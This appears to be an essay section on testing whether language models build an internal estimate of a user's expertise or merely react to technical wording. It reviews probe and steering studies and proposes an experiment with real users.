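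The pushes also weren't very specific. On Llama, the spillover into other traits was 37%, nearly three times the rate at which random pushes switched the targeted answers. Some of this spillover may be legitimate, since a model that changes its estimate of someone's education might reasonably change its estimate of their income too.

The researchers show a few free-form replies that changed with the edits, including a story whose main character changed gender and a different film recommendation, but don't report how often such changes occur. Edits targeting the complexity of the user's reasoning, the trait closest to expertise, switched all of Llama's answers but only 55% of Qwen's and 60% of OLMo's. A natural next experiment would be to edit Llama's internal activity towards "sophisticated" while it answers the shop owner, and see whether it still tells him to make a backup.

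## Tests that tell a judgement of the user from a reaction to the words

People who know more about databases tend to write about them more technically, so a model that infers the user's expertise and one that only reacts to technical wording will usually give similar replies. To tell them apart, researchers need prompts in which the wording suggests one level of expertise and the rest of the evidence suggests another. They can attribute the technical words to someone else, make the cues contradict each other, or change the evidence partway through a conversation. They can also compare how much each cue changes different features of the reply.

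### The user's jargon and someone else's

In the public lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) describe a conversation with ChatGPT in Portuguese, where adjectives agree with the gender of the person they describe. ChatGPT addressed the user in the masculine until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then used a feminine adjective. It may have inferred that the user was a woman, or the word "dress" may have made feminine forms more likely without any such inference.

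The lecture also includes a test designed to separate these explanations, using a probe for socioeconomic status. Viégas and Wattenberg put car brands, ordered by average price from Kia to Rolls-Royce, into the sentences "I have a {brand} car" and "George told me his friend has a {brand} car". If the probe reacts only to brand names, its output should be similar for both sentences. If it reads an estimate of the user, its output should vary with the price of the user's car but hardly at all with the price of the friend's car. They also tried "My dad has a {brand} car". A father's Rolls-Royce is some evidence of the user's wealth, though weaker evidence than owning one. Viégas and Wattenberg interpreted the results as evidence for an internal user model over simple word associations.

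The test rules out a probe that only recognizes brand names, but a slightly more complicated reaction to the words could still pass it. For example, the probe might give a brand more weight when it comes soon after "I have". The test also covers only the probe, not the chatbot's replies. The lecture gives only one example of how steering affects those replies, in which a user in Boston asks how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot says that plenty of airlines offer direct or connecting flights when the user's status is set to "middle", but that there are no direct flights when it is set to "low". The existence of a direct flight doesn't depend on the passenger's income, so steering changed more than the register of the reply.

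Even a probe that passes the test may be reading a state that the model uses for any person, not just the user. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B prompts describing eight people in turn, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. While the model read about one person, its activations contained that person's trait and, in a largely separate set of directions, the previous person's trait. A model needs this kind of separation to attribute traits to the right person. But the results looked the same when the user and the assistant described themselves as when the prompts described invented characters, so the model apparently had no representation reserved for facts about the user.

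A probe trained on conversations where the user is the only person discussed could therefore learn to detect "the person in this passage is an expert". It would then misclassify the shop owner as an expert when he writes about his brilliant database administrator. The gender probe that gave a higher probability that the user was male after "My husband and I" may have made this kind of mistake.

A similar test for expertise would compare jargon the user writes with jargon the user quotes. The administrator might write, "The planner ignores the B-tree on customer_id. What should I check first?" The owner might write, "Our developer left a note: 'The planner ignores the B-tree on customer_id.' What should I check first?"

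If experts and novices are equally likely to pass on somebody else's note, the probability that the owner in the earlier example is an expert stays at 0.3. A model that judges the user should then leave definitions out of its replies to 31% of people in his position. If the model reacts to "B-tree" no matter who wrote it, the share should be closer to 64%, the figure for people who use the term themselves.

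A defender of the correlation account could reply that quoted notes often get plain answers in the training text, and that a model can learn this link too. The experimenter should therefore attribute the sentence in many ways, such as a forwarded email, an exam question or a remark by the owner's brother-in-law. If the model went back to defining terms in every case, including the unusual ones, it would need some general way of tracking whose words it is reading, which is a large part of what the inference account claims.

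The nearest existing test involving expertise comes from *When Truth Is Overridden*, which varied the user's stated level and also compared "I believe" with "They believe" in front of the same wrong answer. Models agreed less often with the third-person version, which also changed their internal activity less, particularly in the last layers. The user's stated level made little difference, and the activations for beginners, intermediate users and advanced users largely overlapped. This is evidence against a strong estimate of expertise in that task, but activations that overlap on the whole can still differ along one direction that the model uses elsewhere.

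The user's expertise also has to be in the subject of the question. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses prompts in which the user claims related expertise, unrelated expertise, or none. A tax lawyer who asks about a slow database can truthfully call herself an expert, but she needs the same definitions as the shop owner. If the model leaves them out when she calls herself an expert, it is reacting to the word or to her status.

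### Cues that contradict each other

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied users whose interests clash with what they say about themselves. In one conversation, a user says he is male and then discusses clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies. Each conversation was built from templates and had an introduction and six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The study tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and covered users' age, gender, race and socioeconomic status.

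When users didn't state the trait, stereotyped topics could greatly change the probes' classifications. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe on Gemma classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. But when users asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers.

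Stating the trait reduced these effects but did not always remove them. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma chose the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. The probe on Llama got the user's gender wrong up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's replies also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points, when the user's gender was relevant to the request.

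This mistake doesn't establish the correlation account, even though a man's interest in clothing design is hardly a reason to doubt that he is a man. A model could make the same mistake while judging the user's gender, if it added up the evidence naively and gave his plain statement too little weight. Suppose men and women are equally likely at the start, and the introduction makes the odds 99 to 1 that the user is a man. Each of the next six interests is three times as common among women, and the model treats them as independent. Together, the interests favour "woman" by 3⁶, or 729 to 1, so the model would put the probability that the user is a woman at 729/(729 + 99), or 0.88. If each interest were only twice as common among women, the probability would be 0.39.

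The probes may also have measured something other than a judgement of the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained them only on introductions, where a trait is either stated or absent. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* based its stated-trait probes on this method, and their scores fell from 0.98 or more to about 0.4 in natural conversations. Ordinary association also makes "Asian" a more likely continuation of "I think the race of this user is" after several messages about miso soup and similar topics. The replies may not reflect a judgement either. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user at a festival with Korean street food and K-pop, which could simply continue the topic.

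Steering the models back towards the stated group largely worked. But when users hadn't stated a group, steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. This result is hard to explain if the probe had found the only way the stereotypes affect the replies.

When users' claims about their expertise contradict what they show they know, a model should often go by what they show, because it is usually better evidence. A useful test would therefore separate correct understanding from technical vocabulary. One user writes, "The list goes by date first and then by customer, so it can't help us find one customer, can it?" This user understands how an index on two columns works but uses no jargon. Another uses real technical terms in a sentence that makes no sense: "The B-tree on customer_id can't help until we normalize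 the foreign key, can it?"

A model that estimates what the user knows should rate the first user as more expert, whereas one that only reacts to vocabulary should rate the second higher. A word count would probably misjudge both users. The experimenter first has to check that the model can spot the error. She should also ignore any part of the reply that corrects it, because a correction makes the reply longer however the model judges the user. The advice to make a backup is a better measure.

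### Revising the estimate during a conversation

If the user's expertise stays the same, each message should add to the evidence about it. Let *r* be the number of times more likely an expert is than a novice to write a given message. By Bayes' rule, if the messages are independent given the user's level,

odds after *n* messages = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

In the database example, the starting odds that the user is an expert are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Experts use the term "B-tree" eight times as often as novices, so it has an *r* of 8 and raises the probability of expertise to 0.77. Three more messages of the same strength would raise it above 0.99. The order of the messages does not change the product, so if swapping two messages greatly changes the final reply, the model is probably reacting to the latest wording. However, users sometimes learn during a conversation, which justifies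 giving later messages a little more weight.

In the informal project on Python skill, Gemma labelled the user a novice after each of four increasingly expert messages. When the experimenter repeated the test without limiting Gemma to one-word answers, its answers by the end described the user as moving away from being a novice, but still labelled them one.

If the messages showed increasing expertise, Gemma inferred poorly, though it could still have formed an estimate of the user and failed to revise it. But the experimenter chose the messages using the project's own probe, which worked badly in longer conversations, so the messages may have shown less expertise than intended. Gemma's first answer of "novice" also presumably stayed in the conversation, where it could make the same answer more likely next time. Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their questions separately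 and leaving the questions and answers out of the history.

Another informal project, from 2025, found that a probe's prediction changed much faster, but the probe predicted the user's age group instead of expertise. The project used Llama 3.2 3B and conversations in which someone from a different age group took over after two messages. In some conversations the speakers announced the change, as when a child who has been asking about dinosaurs says he has to go to bed and his mother introduces herself. In others nobody announced it, as when a child talks about his teddy bear and the next message asks for a memo about project deadlines. The prediction changed almost at once when the change was announced, and within two turns on average when it wasn't.

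We would expect such quick changes if the model updated an estimate of the user's age, but also if the probe's output mostly depended on the wording of the latest message, since a request for an office memo contains plenty of adult vocabulary. When the experimenter asked Llama to name the user's age group in other conversations, it usually answered "child" regardless of the correct answer.

A retraction would be a better test of revision. The conversation opens with a technical message about the B-tree, and the model answers it. The next message reads, "Sorry, my colleague typed that. I run the shop and I've never used the database. What do I do?" The first message is no longer evidence about the user's knowledge, so a model with a good estimate of that knowledge should now explain things as fully as it would have without it. If the model only reacts to wording, its reply should still be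 more technical, because the technical terms remain in the context. The experimenter could then add a message with no cues about expertise, such as "And the other table?", to see whether the model continues to treat the user as a beginner.

### Effects in the same proportions

If a single estimate drives several features of the reply, different cues should change those features in the same proportions. Suppose a piece of jargon shortens the reply by 40 words and removes two definitions, while a stated job shortens it by 20 words. If both work only through the estimate, the stated job should remove one definition. In the simplest case, the rule is

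effect of a cue on a feature = *a* × *b*

where *a* is how far the cue moves the estimate and *b* is how much the feature changes for each unit of movement. The ratio between two features then depends only on their values of *b*, which are the same for every cue.

With four cues and five features, there are 20 effects to measure. If the cues act through a shared estimate, four values of *a* and five of *b* determine all 20. Only eight of these nine values are free, because doubling every *a* and halving every *b* leaves the effects unchanged. If each cue is linked to each feature separately, all 20 effects can vary freely and would be proportional only by coincidence.

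The rule assumes that each feature changes linearly with the estimate, but a model may drop definitions only once the estimate passes some threshold. The experimenter can allow for this by adjusting the cues until they change one feature, such as length, by the same amount. If the cues act through the same estimate, they have then shifted it equally, and their effects on definitions and warnings should also match, even if those effects aren't linear.

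Another prediction concerns combined cues. One term with an *r* of 8 raises the probability of expertise by 0.47, from 0.3 to 0.77. Two such terms raise it by 0.66, to 0.96, which is 30% less than twice the effect of one. If definitions, warnings and length each depend linearly on this probability, they should all show the same shortfall of about 30%.

Yan and colleagues measured a similar shortfall in film recommendations, where two cues together changed the results by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. The cues concerned different traits, such as race and gender, so a single estimate of one trait doesn't explain the shortfall. The study also didn't compare the shortfall across several features of a reply, as the test for expertise would require.

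Even if the features change in perfect proportion, the variable they share might not be the user's expertise. It could be an estimate of how technical the prompt is, or of how brief an answer the user wants. The test therefore also has to vary who wrote the jargon. If putting the jargon in somebody else's note reduces its effect on every feature by the same fraction, the shared variable depends on who wrote the words. If the effects remain and stay in proportion, the shared variable is probably how technical the prompt is.

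### A proposed experiment with real users

The following experiment is a proposal that combines these tests, and its numbers are only illustrative. It needs real users because results from role-played conversations may not apply to them. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from people who had answered questions about themselves. Kimi K2.6, a large open model, scored 33.0 out of 100 at identifying users' education, where random guessing would score 33.3. By contrast, accuracy for education was 0.96 in the role-played conversations of Chen and colleagues. Kimi K2.6 did better on English proficiency, scoring 70.4, compared with 58.9 for always choosing the most common answer. Probes on two smaller models also did best on English proficiency.

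The same study found that a conversation's topic predicted the model's later advice better than the user's traits did. In one example, the recommended salary depended more on whether the user had been talking about a job search or travel than on the user's age or gender. The proposed experiment therefore keeps the topic fixed.

Twelve hundred people take a test of database knowledge that includes a practical task, because job titles and self-ratings are only rough guides to skill. The researchers recruit experts without degrees, novices with degrees, and second-language writers at every level, so that education and fluency aren't mistaken for expertise. Each participant watches a short demonstration of the same slow database, which is silent so that they don't pick up technical vocabulary from it. Without using a chatbot, they then write a message asking for help, some of them on a phone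 and in a hurry.

The researchers use the messages from 800 participants to train probes that predict the test score from activations and a text-only baseline that predicts it from the words. They test both on the other 400 messages. They also train probes and baselines only on messages that contain database terms, then test them on messages that contain none. Word counts trained on jargon should mostly miss the signs of expertise that remain. Database specialists also read these test messages and estimate each writer's skill. If they can't tell the experts from the novices, the text may contain too little information for a model to do it either.

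For the experiment on replies, the researchers add one statement about the fault to each of the 400 test messages. The statement is technical or plain, true or false, and the user's own or quoted from someone else. The user also claims related expertise, unrelated expertise or none. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions of each message, or 9,600 prompts. The final question stays the same in all of them. Scorers who don't see the prompts score 96,000 replies, ten per prompt, for definitions, warnings, length, vocabulary and whether the advice would work. A smaller set of two-message conversations tests retractions.

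Finally, the researchers steer the model along the probe's direction, using changes no larger than those the cues produce. They compare this with steering along random directions and along a direction for technical text, which they find by contrasting database manuals with popular articles on the same subjects. If the probe has found the state that carries the cues' effects, steering should change the features in the same proportions as the cues do, and keeping the state fixed while a cue changes should remove most of that cue's effect.

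The table shows what to expect if the replies depend on a single estimate of the user's expertise, a single estimate of register, or separate links from cues in the prompt to features of the reply. The last two are versions of the correlation account, since neither includes an estimate of what the user knows.

| Test | User's expertise | Register | Separate links |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user quotes technical words | Most of their effect disappears | Their effect remains | The result varies with the form of the quotation |
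| The user makes a false technical statement | A reply for a beginner | A reply for an expert | Mostly a reply for an expert |
| Different cues affect the same features | Same proportions | Same proportions | Different proportions |
| The user retracts a technical message | All features change as if the message didn't count | The message still makes the reply more technical | Some features change more than others |
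| Probe on messages without database terms | Better than the text-only baseline | Little better than the baseline | Could go either way |
| Steering along the probe's direction | Works better than the direction for technical text | Works no better than that direction | Changes only some features, or changes them in other proportions |

The results could easily be mixed. For example, definitions and warnings might return when the user quotes the jargon, while the reply's vocabulary stays technical. To avoid choosing an interpretation after seeing the results, researchers should decide in advance how much of an effect has to disappear before they attribute it to the model's estimate of the user.

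Researchers should also run the experiment on models of several sizes, because small models may fail at attribution for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. Bogdan and Lindsey found that many models struggled with sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", in which two people share one object, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got them right. Zhong and colleagues report that models can identify some authors from writing style alone. A model that can do that may also detect signs of expertise that a smaller model would miss. Steering requires access to a model's activations, but anyone can run the tests on replies with a commercial chatbot.
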